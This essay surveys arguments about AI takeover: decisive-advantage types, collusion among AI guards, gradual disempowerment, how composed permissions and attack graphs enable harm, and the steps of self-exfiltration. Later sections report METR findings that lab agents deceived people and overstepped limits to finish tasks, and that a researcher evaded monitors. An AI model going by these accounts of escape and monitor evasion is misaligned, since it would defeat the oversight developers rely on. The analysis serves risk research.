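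A good rehearsal requires conditions that will be the same in the real attempt. Two months before Apollo 11, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back. They could learn from this because the Moon's gravity was the same whether or not they meant to land. A misaligned AI might behave differently in a rehearsal because it is a rehearsal. Carlsmith thinks it particularly important that AIs may actively work against attempts to learn about their motives, but he grants that developers might catch an AI attempting a takeover and learn from that.

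Some of Yudkowsky's critics took him to mean that experiments with weaker AIs teach nothing. Paul Christiano accused him of often sliding from "you have to get it right on the first critical try" to this much stronger claim. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay takes the weaker position, and uses NASA's Mars Observer as an example. Previous space probes helped NASA with that mission, but not enough. A defender of Yudkowsky compared the critics to someone who is asked whether a month's painting sales will cover the rent and answers that sales bring in money.

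Several commenters on the essay noticed that the remaining dispute is about how much carries over from before the crossing to after it. Yudkowsky argues that going from today's AIs to superintelligence changes far more than going from a NASA test chamber to space, and that developers understand how AI works far less well than NASA understood space. This comparison is a good reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't measure how far good behaviour transfers. The essay's main examples are machines and armies, which can't show whether a trained disposition survives once the AI that has it can get away with more.

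### Which disagreements are about opportunity

Part of this dispute is about opportunity. Carlsmith does not assume that any single AI will ever be able to take over, and he wants people to prevent it by spreading power widely and improving defences. Collier also doubts that intelligence alone could overcome humanity. Auditors and courts already retain power over the person with a billion dollars, so nobody has to rely entirely on that person's honesty. If people could keep similar power over AI, they would stay in Before indefinitely. Measurements of access, defences and the chance of a successful attack would be good evidence of whether they can.

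Barak accepts that AI systems may become so deeply embedded in society's infrastructure that, if all of them turned malicious at once, they could cause damage up to human extinction. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about whether researchers will by then have strong ways to measure, monitor and predict the risks. Barak hopes they will, but does not take this for granted. Whether the hope is reasonable depends on how far behaviour, and the methods that shape it, generalise. It does not depend on whether opportunities grow smoothly or suddenly, since a model with no harmful aims could gain a great deal of access overnight and remain safe.

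A company can roll out a system in smaller steps, which gives an impatient misaligned system more chances to act while it would probably fail. A patient one would behave well at every step before the crossing, however many steps the company added. A safe first crossing does not end the problem either, because the company may build a more powerful system and have to rely on its motives as well. If each of fifty successive systems carried an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%.

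## The view that there are several thresholds, and some harms without any

Humanity could lose its power to a single AI system, to several that work together, or to many that never communicate. Carlsmith therefore divides decisive strategic advantage into four kinds. AI systems could gain them at different times, and people would have to prevent them in different ways.

His division depends on how he counts agents. Copies of one model are a single agent if they share a history and work towards the same outcome in the world. Copies that each care only about their own fate are separate agents, and so are models from different companies, even if they want similar things. He compares this to human clones. An altruist's clones would act as one because they would all want the same things for the world, while a selfish person's clones would each look after themselves.

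### Four kinds of decisive advantage

An AI agent has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI agent. It might, for example, copy itself onto thousands of outside computers and improve itself there faster than anyone could respond. Disaster could then happen if just this one agent tried to take over. Carlsmith thinks people should aim to prevent any agent from reaching this position, and that they plausibly could by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each AI system. Preventing this would be difficult if one agent could gain power very quickly or started far ahead of the others.

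A group of agents has a coordination advantage if its members could agree to take over together and would succeed. Agents that ran the armed forces, the power grids and most cybersecurity might have this advantage even if none of them could seize power alone. It leads to disaster only if the members want to take over and do act together. Carlsmith considers a coordination advantage harder to avoid than a single agent's ability to seize power alone, and he expects some group to gain one eventually if companies keep developing and deploying AI without restraint.

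AI agents have a short-term correlation advantage if humanity would lose its power when many of them tried to seize it within a short period, even without any agreement between them. A war might prompt such attempts, because agents in many countries could each notice that the authorities were distracted. One agent's visible attempt might also lead others to try, either to share in the gains or to act before a failed attempt brought tighter controls. If ten agents each had an independent 1% chance of trying in a given week, all ten would try in the same week about once in 10^20 weeks. But if they shared a hidden tendency that one event could trigger, all ten might act whenever that event occurred. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is even harder to avoid than a coordination advantage, because cutting off communication between the agents would not remove it.

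With a long-term correlation advantage, the agents could act months or years apart and still leave humanity powerless. Carlsmith imagines one agent escaping from its company and copying itself across server farms in one country. Later another agent does the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing about the first. The agents' choices need only be loosely similar for this to end in disaster, but people must also repeatedly fail to contain them. Carlsmith thinks a long-term correlation advantage is easier to avoid than a short-term one, because people have time to deal with one escape before the next if the escapes come six months apart instead of a few days.

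### Using AI systems to restrain each other

People can deny a powerful agent a unilateral advantage by setting other agents to guard it, and Carlsmith suspects that this will become necessary. It may take a superintelligent cybersecurity agent to stop a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to supervise an assistant whose work no human can follow. Once people rely on agents B, C and D to restrain agent A, A can no longer take over alone. But the four might be able to take over together, because the agents that were restraining A would be working with it. Guarding A with other AIs therefore helps to create a coordination advantage for the group.

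Carlsmith acknowledges two gaps in this argument. People may be able to restrain A without relying so heavily on agents, by using AI tools that don't pursue goals, software whose behaviour humans can verify, or technologies that favour defenders. The guards must also be able to coordinate, and they may never agree on a plan if they can communicate only through channels that people monitor. Carlsmith calls research on preventing such coordination neglected. He thinks prevention could be an important defence against AI systems that are only somewhat superhuman, but he doubts that it would work against highly superintelligent ones.

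Human societies already face a similar risk. Nobody can take over the world alone, but an army could overthrow most governments if all its soldiers agreed to. Carlsmith asks how much of our comfort with such groups depends on their members' good motives and how much on other protections. One of those protections is probably that soldiers have different families, loyalties and fears. AI guards that all run on the same model might differ much less, and the same flaw could corrupt them all.

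### Opportunity can grow without any new permission

An agent's opportunities can grow while its permissions stay the same if its advantage depends on how the rest of the world could respond. Suppose forty banks of equal size process a country's payments, and each could handle 25% more than its usual load. If an agent shut down one bank's systems, the other banks could easily take over its payments. They could also cope with losing eight banks, because the remaining 32 could do the work of forty by running at 125% of their usual load, but they would fall short if nine were down.

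Suppose the banks adopt the same AI model one after another, and each gives it the power to shut down payments. Once the ninth bank installs it, the copies together can disrupt payments across the country, even though nobody has changed the permissions of the first eight copies. Each bank might have run a careful staged rollout and correctly concluded that its own agent could do only limited damage.

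A crisis could have the same effect even if the model gained no new customers. If a surge in payments left each bank able to handle only 5% more, the system would survive the loss of one bank but not of two. These figures are invented, and real payment systems have other backups. The banks could also raise the threshold by adding spare capacity, so opportunities can shrink or grow while the model's permissions stay the same.

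If the copies had the same aims for the world, Carlsmith would count them as one agent, even though nine banks had installed them separately. The copies could also cause the disruption without any harmful aims. Stix and colleagues include ordinary malfunctions among the possible triggers of a loss of control, and one faulty update could stop all nine copies at once. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to examine how a failure might cascade through connected systems, and to do so again at set intervals and whenever the risks change. To follow this advice properly, a bank would need to know what the other banks had installed.

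### Degrees of loss of control

A national payments failure would be serious, but people could recover from it. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, it would probably count as bounded loss of control, which is the middle category. Deviation is the category below, and strict loss of control, the highest, means permanent harm to humanity as a whole. In one bounded scenario that they take from earlier work, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl and the system resists removal, but people eventually take it offline. Such a system could cause a catastrophe without being able to overcome humanity.

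To place events on the scale, Stix and colleagues searched 130 publications and found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic cost. They put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. That figure is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. They place strict loss of control at the level of an existential catastrophe, and say that none of the boundaries is exact.

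Stix and colleagues define severity and persistence as separate criteria, but they used the same cost estimate for both. Their graph therefore cannot distinguish a terrible event that ends quickly from a milder one that nobody can stop. They list such cases as a subject for future research.

The boundaries also mark amounts of harm, not thresholds in access. Nothing important changes for an agent when the damage it could do rises from $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion. To find a threshold, researchers would need to know which combinations of skill and access make bounded or strict loss of control possible. Stix and colleagues report that there is no agreement on which capabilities matter, which smaller skills make them up, or at what level each becomes critical.

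AI companies' own warning levels differ too. In the 2025 policies that Stix and colleagues quote, Anthropic's first level for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's first level was a substantial acceleration of AI progress compared with historical rates. A model could reach one level without reaching the other, and neither company framed its level in terms of losing control. Two modest abilities might also be dangerous together, and a company that set a separate level for each would probably miss that danger.

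Stix and colleagues therefore recommend giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires, without waiting for agreement on the thresholds. The advice is sensible, but a company that follows it still won't know how close its system is to being able to cause a bounded loss of control.

### Harms that build up

Stix and colleagues left the disempowerment of humanity off their scale because its nature is so uncertain. Other researchers think that disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation could result from many smaller harms, none of which would be catastrophic alone.

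In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt, as when a misaligned superintelligence seizes the world's resources. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses this distinction to argue for considering more ways an existential threat could arise.

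Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated evidence has made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets. People no longer trust one another or their governments, so they fail to organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

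The thresholds in this account are in society rather than in any one AI system's access. Kasirzadeh compares the process to a glass that eventually shatters under increasing pressure. A cyberattack that a healthy society would survive might destroy a fragile one, so years of small harms could greatly increase the opportunities of any AI system capable of such an attack. She argues that a modest disturbance might be enough, but the scenario illustrates this less well, because simultaneous attacks on three continents' power grids would be a disaster for any society.

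The main objection Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly reach all the others, as COVID-19 did. Her hypothesis requires harm that is both worldwide and permanent. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread worldwide, but it doesn't show that the harm would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

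### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that need not involve a collapse or an attack. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies depend on workers and customers, governments on taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas on people to spread them. Voting and consumer choice give people some deliberate control, but they have much of their influence because these systems can't work without them.

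AI could remove that dependence step by step. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster AI gains an advantage over competitors that don't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. As wages shrink as a share of the economy, so does the tax revenue from ordinary citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to answer to their people. Police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated forces would no longer have to worry about that.

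One institution may not be able to correct another. If workers lose their incomes, the state could tax AI companies and support everyone, but people would then rely on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but lose their say in how the world develops. In absolute disempowerment, they may struggle to obtain food, energy or land because AI systems can use these resources more profitably.

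All of this could happen even if no AI system wanted power or disobeyed. It would still increase what AI systems could do if they tried to take power. Agents that ran the police, the army and the banks might well have a coordination advantage, even if each got its job for ordinary commercial or administrative reasons. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay guessed that in the most likely near-term failure, competition would squeeze out human control first and AI systems would gain a decisive advantage only later.

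The main objection to this account is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička adds that AI will spread differently in the United States, the European Union and China, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

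This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but a weaker argument against the danger itself. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss resistance too, and argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Resistance would therefore have to succeed before governments automated their security forces. Jedlička slightly overstates the case against Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries. But in her account, citizens' resistance to surveillance leads to more surveillance, which is the one-sided feedback Jedlička complains about.

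Jedlička holds that fear of advanced AI could still cause a sudden political break before the technology arrives. People may react to what they expect AI to do, as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. If so, the defences around AI systems might strengthen or weaken abruptly even while companies were widening access in small steps.

### What a staged rollout would notice

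A staged rollout could detect some of the individual harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, such as a company's assistant spreading false stories or criminals taking over its devices. But the company could not judge from its own product how fragile the power grid, the banks and public trust had become, since most of the strain would come from elsewhere. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they found, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole financial system. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which early signs would show that society was approaching one, so these bodies would not yet know when to issue a warning.

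Gradual disempowerment would be harder to detect because every AI system could pass every stage honestly. Suppose a tax office hands over its decisions to AI in fifty stages, each of which cuts the share that people make by 2% of its previous level. No stage looks alarming compared with the one before, but people end up making only about 36% of the decisions they once made. If errors and delays fall throughout, the managers will see fifty successes. Workers might also misread the early signs. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before it is complete.

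Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. They admit that many institutions have no outside standard to measure against. A tax office can count the decisions its staff still make, but no one can tell from that count at what point citizens have lost their influence over the office.

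Even if someone noticed the problem, the office might be unable to return to an earlier stage. Once it has dismissed its inspectors and stopped training new ones, withdrawing the AI's permissions would leave nobody to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to cut back on training people as soon as a task looks likely to be automated, so the rollout could become irreversible well before its last stage.

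## Does access granted piece by piece add up smoothly?

In many accounts departments, one clerk can add suppliers to the books and another can approve payments. Neither clerk alone can pay an invented supplier, but someone with both permissions could. If a company gave an AI agent the first permission in March and the second in June, the two steps might look equally small in its rollout plan, but the agent could steal this way only after the second.

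Economists call two things complements when each is worth more with the other, like a left shoe and a right shoe. Permissions are complements when a plan needs several of them, because the agent can't carry out the plan until it has the last one. Permissions can also be substitutes. An agent that can already send email gains little from a second email account.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models this idea mathematically. The model has a list of rules, each of which lets a system with certain abilities obtain a further one. One starts with the abilities the system was given and applies the rules until they add nothing new. In Spera's example, a program for booking trips starts with two abilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile, and ends up with twelve. One of these, offering a discounted package, requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and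 travel insurance together. A set of abilities is safe if the rules never lead from it to anything on a forbidden list.

Two safe sets of abilities can become unsafe when someone combines them. In the smallest case, two abilities together produce a forbidden result that neither produces alone, so a company that checked each ability separately would approve both. Two agents with one ability each could also produce the result by working together. Withdrawing an ability never makes a safe set unsafe in this model, but in practice it might if the ability was a safeguard, such as being able to ask a person for approval.

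Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera's newer contribution is to estimate how often agents' ordinary work has joint requirements. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections for testing agents with several tools. A program inferred many of the requirements, and Spera works at a company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the method. The figure is still fair evidence that joint requirements are common, but it doesn't measure harmful plans, so it can't show how many permissions a catastrophic plan would need.

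### Ten permissions and one harmful plan

Suppose a company could give an agent ten permissions, and one harmful plan needs a particular four of them. If the agent holds six permissions chosen at random, there are 210 possible selections, and 15 of them include all four that the plan needs. The probability that the plan is open to the agent is therefore 15/210, or about 7.1%. For any other number of permissions, the probability is the number of ways to choose four of the agent's permissions, divided by 210. The table also gives results for two variations discussed below.

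| Permissions held | One plan is open | The same plan, with a substitute for one item | At least one of two separate plans is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 7.1% | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| 7 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| 9 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Averaged over every order in which the company might grant the permissions, the probability that the single plan is possible rises steadily, from 0.5% at four permissions to 33.3% at eight and 60% at nine. In any one order, though, the plan is impossible until the agent receives the last of the four permissions the plan requires, and possible from then on. That permission comes at the tenth grant in 40% of orders and at the ninth in about 27%.

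After eight grants, a company that didn't know which four permissions mattered could reasonably estimate a one-in-three chance that the agent could carry out the plan. That estimate would describe the company's uncertainty rather than a partial opportunity, since the agent would either hold all four permissions or lack at least one.

The average matters more when many companies deploy similar agents. If a thousand companies each granted four permissions at random, the plan would be possible at about five of them. With six permissions each, it would be possible at about 71. Some agents might misbehave while most companies were still far from danger, which supports Barak's expectation that wide use will reveal failures. These early failures help only if other companies hear about them and the world can survive several of them.

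Companies choose permissions deliberately rather than at random. A cautious company would withhold the ones it considered most dangerous, such as spending money or changing live software, so more of the rise in opportunity would come with the last few grants. A company in a hurry might grant everything a job required at once. If a useful job needed the same four permissions as the harmful plan, the plan would become possible on the first day.

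### Alternative routes

If a second harmful plan needs four other permissions, the chance that at least one plan is open is 14.3% at six permissions and 64.4% at eight. At nine it is 100%, because the one missing permission can block only one of the plans. A substitute within a single plan raises the chance by less. If either of two permissions would serve as the plan's fourth item, the chance that the plan is open is 11.9% at six permissions and 44.4% at eight.

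Extra plans also make it harder to know which permissions to withhold. With one plan, the company could safely grant nine permissions as long as the one it withheld was among the four the plan needed. With two separate plans, it has to withhold one permission from each, and it can do that reliably only if it knows about both. A more skilful model might also find a plan that nobody had thought of, and then a permission that used to be safe to grant would no longer be safe.

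The more harmful plans there are, the more smoothly the number that are possible rises as permissions are granted. In the extreme case, every set of four permissions would make a different harmful plan possible. Whatever order the permissions were granted in, one plan would be possible with four of them, 15 with six, 70 with eight and 210 with ten. The increases would keep getting larger, and the tenth permission alone would add 84 plans, more than the first eight combined.

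An agent can cause minor harm in many ways, so its opportunities for minor harm probably grow fairly smoothly, though at an increasing rate. Catastrophic plans are probably much rarer. If there are only a few, each may become possible with a single grant of access, when nothing comparable was possible before.

### When systems connect to other systems

So far, the ten permissions have made up all of the agent's access. In a real company, a system the agent can use may have access to other systems. Security specialists map these connections with attack graphs, in which the points are accounts, computers and groups of users. An arrow from one point to another means that control of the first gives access to the second. Defenders can then look for chains of arrows that lead from an ordinary account to the most powerful ones.

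*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) credits Dunagan, Zheng and Simon with bringing this idea to company directories, the databases that record who may use what. In 2009 they described how access to one account could lead to another and then another, which they called an "identity snowball attack". Many companies now routinely map these chains of access as part of their security work.

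A chain works only if every link exists, so links are complements too. The simplest model of how they add up is the random graph, which Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1959. In this model, each pair of systems has the same small chance of being linked, independently of all other pairs. Let c be the average number of links per system, and S the share of systems in the largest connected group.

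A system is outside the largest group only if none of its links leads into it. On average, a system would have cS links to members of the group, and in a large network the probability of having none is exp(−cS). Since the share of systems outside the group is 1 − S, it follows that

S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 always satisfies this equation. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) shows that a second solution appears only if c is greater than 1, because the right-hand side must grow faster than S when S is close to zero. So when systems average fewer than one link each, every connected group is a negligible share of a large network. The largest group contains about 18% of all systems at c = 1.1 and about 80% at c = 2.

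In a network of 10,000 systems, raising c, the average number of links per system, from 0.9 to 1.1 means going from 4,500 links to 5,500, since each link counts for the systems at both ends. Before the change, a system belongs to a group of about ten on average. Afterwards, one group contains about 1,760 systems. An administrator who approved the thousand new links one at a time might see nothing unusual about any of them.

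*Random graphs as models of networks* compares the change at c = 1 to a continuous phase transition in physics. Although c = 1 is a threshold, S rises continuously from zero there, at first by about two percentage points for every 0.01 added to c. A particular agent's access can still jump. If the agent can reach five systems outside the large group, one new link into the group gives it access to about 1,760 more. With the ten permissions, too, the average rose smoothly even though each history contained a jump.

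### Where real networks differ from random ones

Real networks usually have hubs, which are a few systems with far more links than the rest. Hubs allow a large group to form at a lower average number of links. In an invented network where 60% of systems have no links, 39% have one and 1% have twenty, the average is 0.59 links per system. A random graph with that average would have no large group, but Newman's equations for networks with hubs give one group containing about 14% of the systems.

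Other features tend to limit an agent's reach. Newman points out that real networks are clustered: two systems linked to a third are often linked to each other, so many links lead back to places the agent could already reach. Links may also work in only one direction, as when an administrator's computer can control an office printer but not the other way around.

*The epidemiology of lateral movement* (Powell, 2019) maps a real company network of 3,389 systems, each with administrator rights over 2.6 others on average. The direction of these links mattered a great deal. If one ignores it, about 70% of the systems form a single group. But an intruder following the links in the right direction could reach only 2.9 other systems from an average starting point, hardly more than the 2.6 accessible directly. In a random network with the same number of one-way links, about 90% of systems could each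 reach about 90% of the network.

Many of the links in Powell's network led to the same two systems, each of which was open to 1,853 others, and most chains ended quickly. Powell warns that the numbers are specific to this network. They also cover only standing administrator rights. The paper then adds temporary logins, which can create a route that disappears when somebody logs out, so what an agent can reach could change during a working day.

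Another company's network looked flatter. *Hopper* (2021), a study of how to detect intruders, used records of logins between machines at the file-sharing company Dropbox. The shortest route from one machine to another had 2.12 steps on average and never more than seven. Some machines, including those that checked passwords and those that administrators used, had login connections with more than a hundred others.

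Permissions in many companies roughly follow the organisation chart. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) describes the result as a tree with extra links. For example, someone in human resources may have a good reason to use data on a marketing computer, and the exception that allows this links two branches that the chart keeps apart. An AI agent that fetched information from every department would need many of these exceptions, and could itself become a hub.

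Hubs also give defenders an efficient way to limit an agent's reach. Newman reports that removing the most connected points can quickly break up a network with hubs, while removing points at random usually has little effect. In Powell's network, removing one system would have cut off around 20% of the largest group. A company that guarded a few such systems well might be able to grant many more permissions elsewhere without greatly increasing what its agents could reach.

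### How agents' access is changing

Nobody has a full record of the access that companies give their agents. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, measured part of it by counting tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to other programs. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them by whether they read information (perception tools), analyse it (reasoning tools), or change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email (action tools). Fourteen people with postgraduate training in machine learning each checked a hundred tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

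Stein estimated how much people used the tools from monthly downloads of the packages that contained them, though download figures existed for only about a fifth of the packages. Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50%. The number of public packages that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Most action tools supported work of moderate importance, such as managing computer systems, but finance had a disproportionate number of high-stakes tools.

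The shift towards action tools matters because an agent that can only read and reason may deceive its user but can't carry out most harmful plans itself. An action tool could be the missing permission for many of those plans. Counting permissions is less informative when tools are general-purpose, since a browser can stand in for dozens of narrower ones. In the ten-permission example, a browser would replace several permissions, so granting it could allow plans that would otherwise have needed three or four grants.

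Stein fitted smooth curves to the monthly figures, but each figure adds up the choices of thousands of developers. The totals would look just as smooth if each developer had an agent whose opportunities grew in jumps, so the curves aren't evidence for the gradual view.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people give an agent once it has its tools. It measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by its user. The median period was about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

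This growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that improving skill was not its only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more, or given it more ambitious work. The longest periods have become somewhat shorter since mid-January, possibly because many new users arrived and people went back from hobby projects to their jobs.

Anthropic also found that people allowed the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving any of its steps in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This share rose gradually, although a user who switches off approvals makes a large change to that session all at once. Experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

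More people are also using such agents. In a later report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic said the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

For the 2026 autonomy study, Anthropic also looked at almost a million actions by agents its customers had built. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are encouraging for the average action, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved in 67% of actions in complex tasks, compared with 87% in the simplest ones. Anthropic's own model made these judgements, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

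### What the figures miss about reachable access

To apply the ten-permission example to a real agent, we would need to know which tools it has at the same time. Stein's figures measure how popular each tool is across all users, not which tools a particular agent combines. They count installations rather than use, and they exclude tools that companies build for themselves. Knowing that an agent's browser tool was downloaded also reveals almost nothing about what the agent does with it.

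Similarly, Anthropic could see each action its customers' agents took but could not link the actions into sequences. An agent might take ten steps that are each easy to reverse but that together produce something nobody could undo. Each step would still count as reversible in the figures.

Neither study could measure access that people had left open by mistake, such as the weakness OpenAI's long-running model found in its sandbox. Attack graphs come closer to measuring it, but *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) notes that companies treat theirs as sensitive, and its own example is an artificial graph of a company with 500 computers. Outside researchers therefore have few chances to check whether real companies are near a threshold.

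A company can draw its own map, though, and use it before each new grant to work out what the agent could reach with everything it already has. Spera's procedure for applying the rules is fast because its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the map. But it can find only the combinations that someone has written down as rules, and a connection forgotten in the rollout plan would be missing from the map too.

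## Is escape from the developer's control a jump?

A company that finds a forgotten connection can close it, because its agents run on computers it controls. It would lose that power after a self-exfiltration, because a copy of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) would be on somebody else's computer.

In 2023, Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a developer controls a model if it is running on the developer's servers. If it runs elsewhere, the developer can ask the machine's owner for help, but the owner may not reply or may refuse. Leike thought the loss of control would probably be permanent, because copies and backups are easy to make and somebody would have to find every one.

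In 2024 METR introduced a "rogue replication threat model", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) adds that once such agents spread, they can't be contained at a single point because every copy has to be disabled.

### What the developer would lose

A developer can withdraw a model's permissions, watch what it does, retrain it or switch it off. All four safeguards depend on the developer running the computers. Suppose each safeguard independently stops half of all harmful attempts, so that about 6% succeed. If the model escaped, all four would fail at once and the success rate would jump to 100%. If they failed one at a time instead, the rate would rise to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and then 100%, and the developer might notice along the way.

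These invented figures exaggerate the change, because the outside world also has safeguards. Banks block suspicious payments, hosting companies cut off customers who don't pay, and police seize servers. An escaped model also loses much of what its developer gave it, such as access to the company's code and cloud budget, and the trust of its staff.

An agent can also leave its sandbox without taking its weights. A program called a harness sends requests to the model and acts on its answers, and a copy of that program on an outside computer could keep using the model if it had a valid password. The agent would still depend on its developer, who could stop it by cancelling the password or, with more disruption, by switching off the model for everybody.

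### The steps on the way out

To become independent, an agent would have to leave its sandbox, run unnoticed, copy its weights, obtain computers and survive a search. The OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as discussed in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, completed the first step. But developers probably keep model weights on separate machines from the ones where agents run code, and guard them better. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox may therefore be no closer to the weights than an outside hacker who has broken into an office computer.

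Weights are also large. The biggest downloadable model that Air and colleagues tested takes up about 119 gigabytes, so copying it out would take about four months if a developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that held it to one gigabyte a day. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. Under such a rule, an agent with one employee's permissions would still have to persuade a second person to approve access.

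An escaped model would need computers to run on. Air and colleagues put the rent at $1–2 an hour for each copy of the smaller downloadable models, or $24–48 a day, and at $5–8 an hour for the biggest one. Few tests suggest that agents can reliably earn this. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. An agent might break into computers instead of renting them, but then it would have to keep their owners from noticing.

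Escape can take many steps and yet end in a jump. An agent that has completed every step except copying its weights is still running on machines that its developer can switch off. If somebody is monitoring the agent, the earlier steps provide several chances to catch it before it escapes.

### What METR found inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the early steps of an escape. METR assessed whether agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 could start a rogue deployment, and how much resistance such a deployment could survive. It defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers),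 and shared private information about how it used and monitored these models.

METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. METR's "opportunity" is therefore mostly about the safeguards, while the wider sense also covers the agent's skill and access.

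The agents' abilities were uneven. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. 80,000 Hours reports that, in one test, Anthropic's best internal models were barely better than chance at telling 16 effective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones.

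METR found that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. For example, according to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular AI model through an account that had no credit left, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. But an agent might still start a rogue deployment for a mundane reason, such as getting more computing power for its task.

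The companies' monitors varied in quality. They caught many harmful actions, but a METR researcher playing a rogue model inside Anthropic got past the monitors there with modest effort. Nobody was monitoring his notes, an advantage that a real model would lack. METR thinks monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his planning, and they can read the planning of the most capable models, which have to do their long reasoning in text. Even a model that avoided detection at first would have to take many actions to achieve much. According to 80,000 Hours, the researcher expected Anthropic to catch such a model within days, or weeks at most, and then undo most of what it had done.

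METR's conclusions depend on how much resistance a rogue deployment would have to survive. At the lowest level of resistance, an agent would take about as much computing power as the employee it worked for could use, run other agents on it, and hide this from casual oversight. METR judged that agents at all four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do this. At Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, that computing power might have been enough to run about one copy of an existing frontier model.

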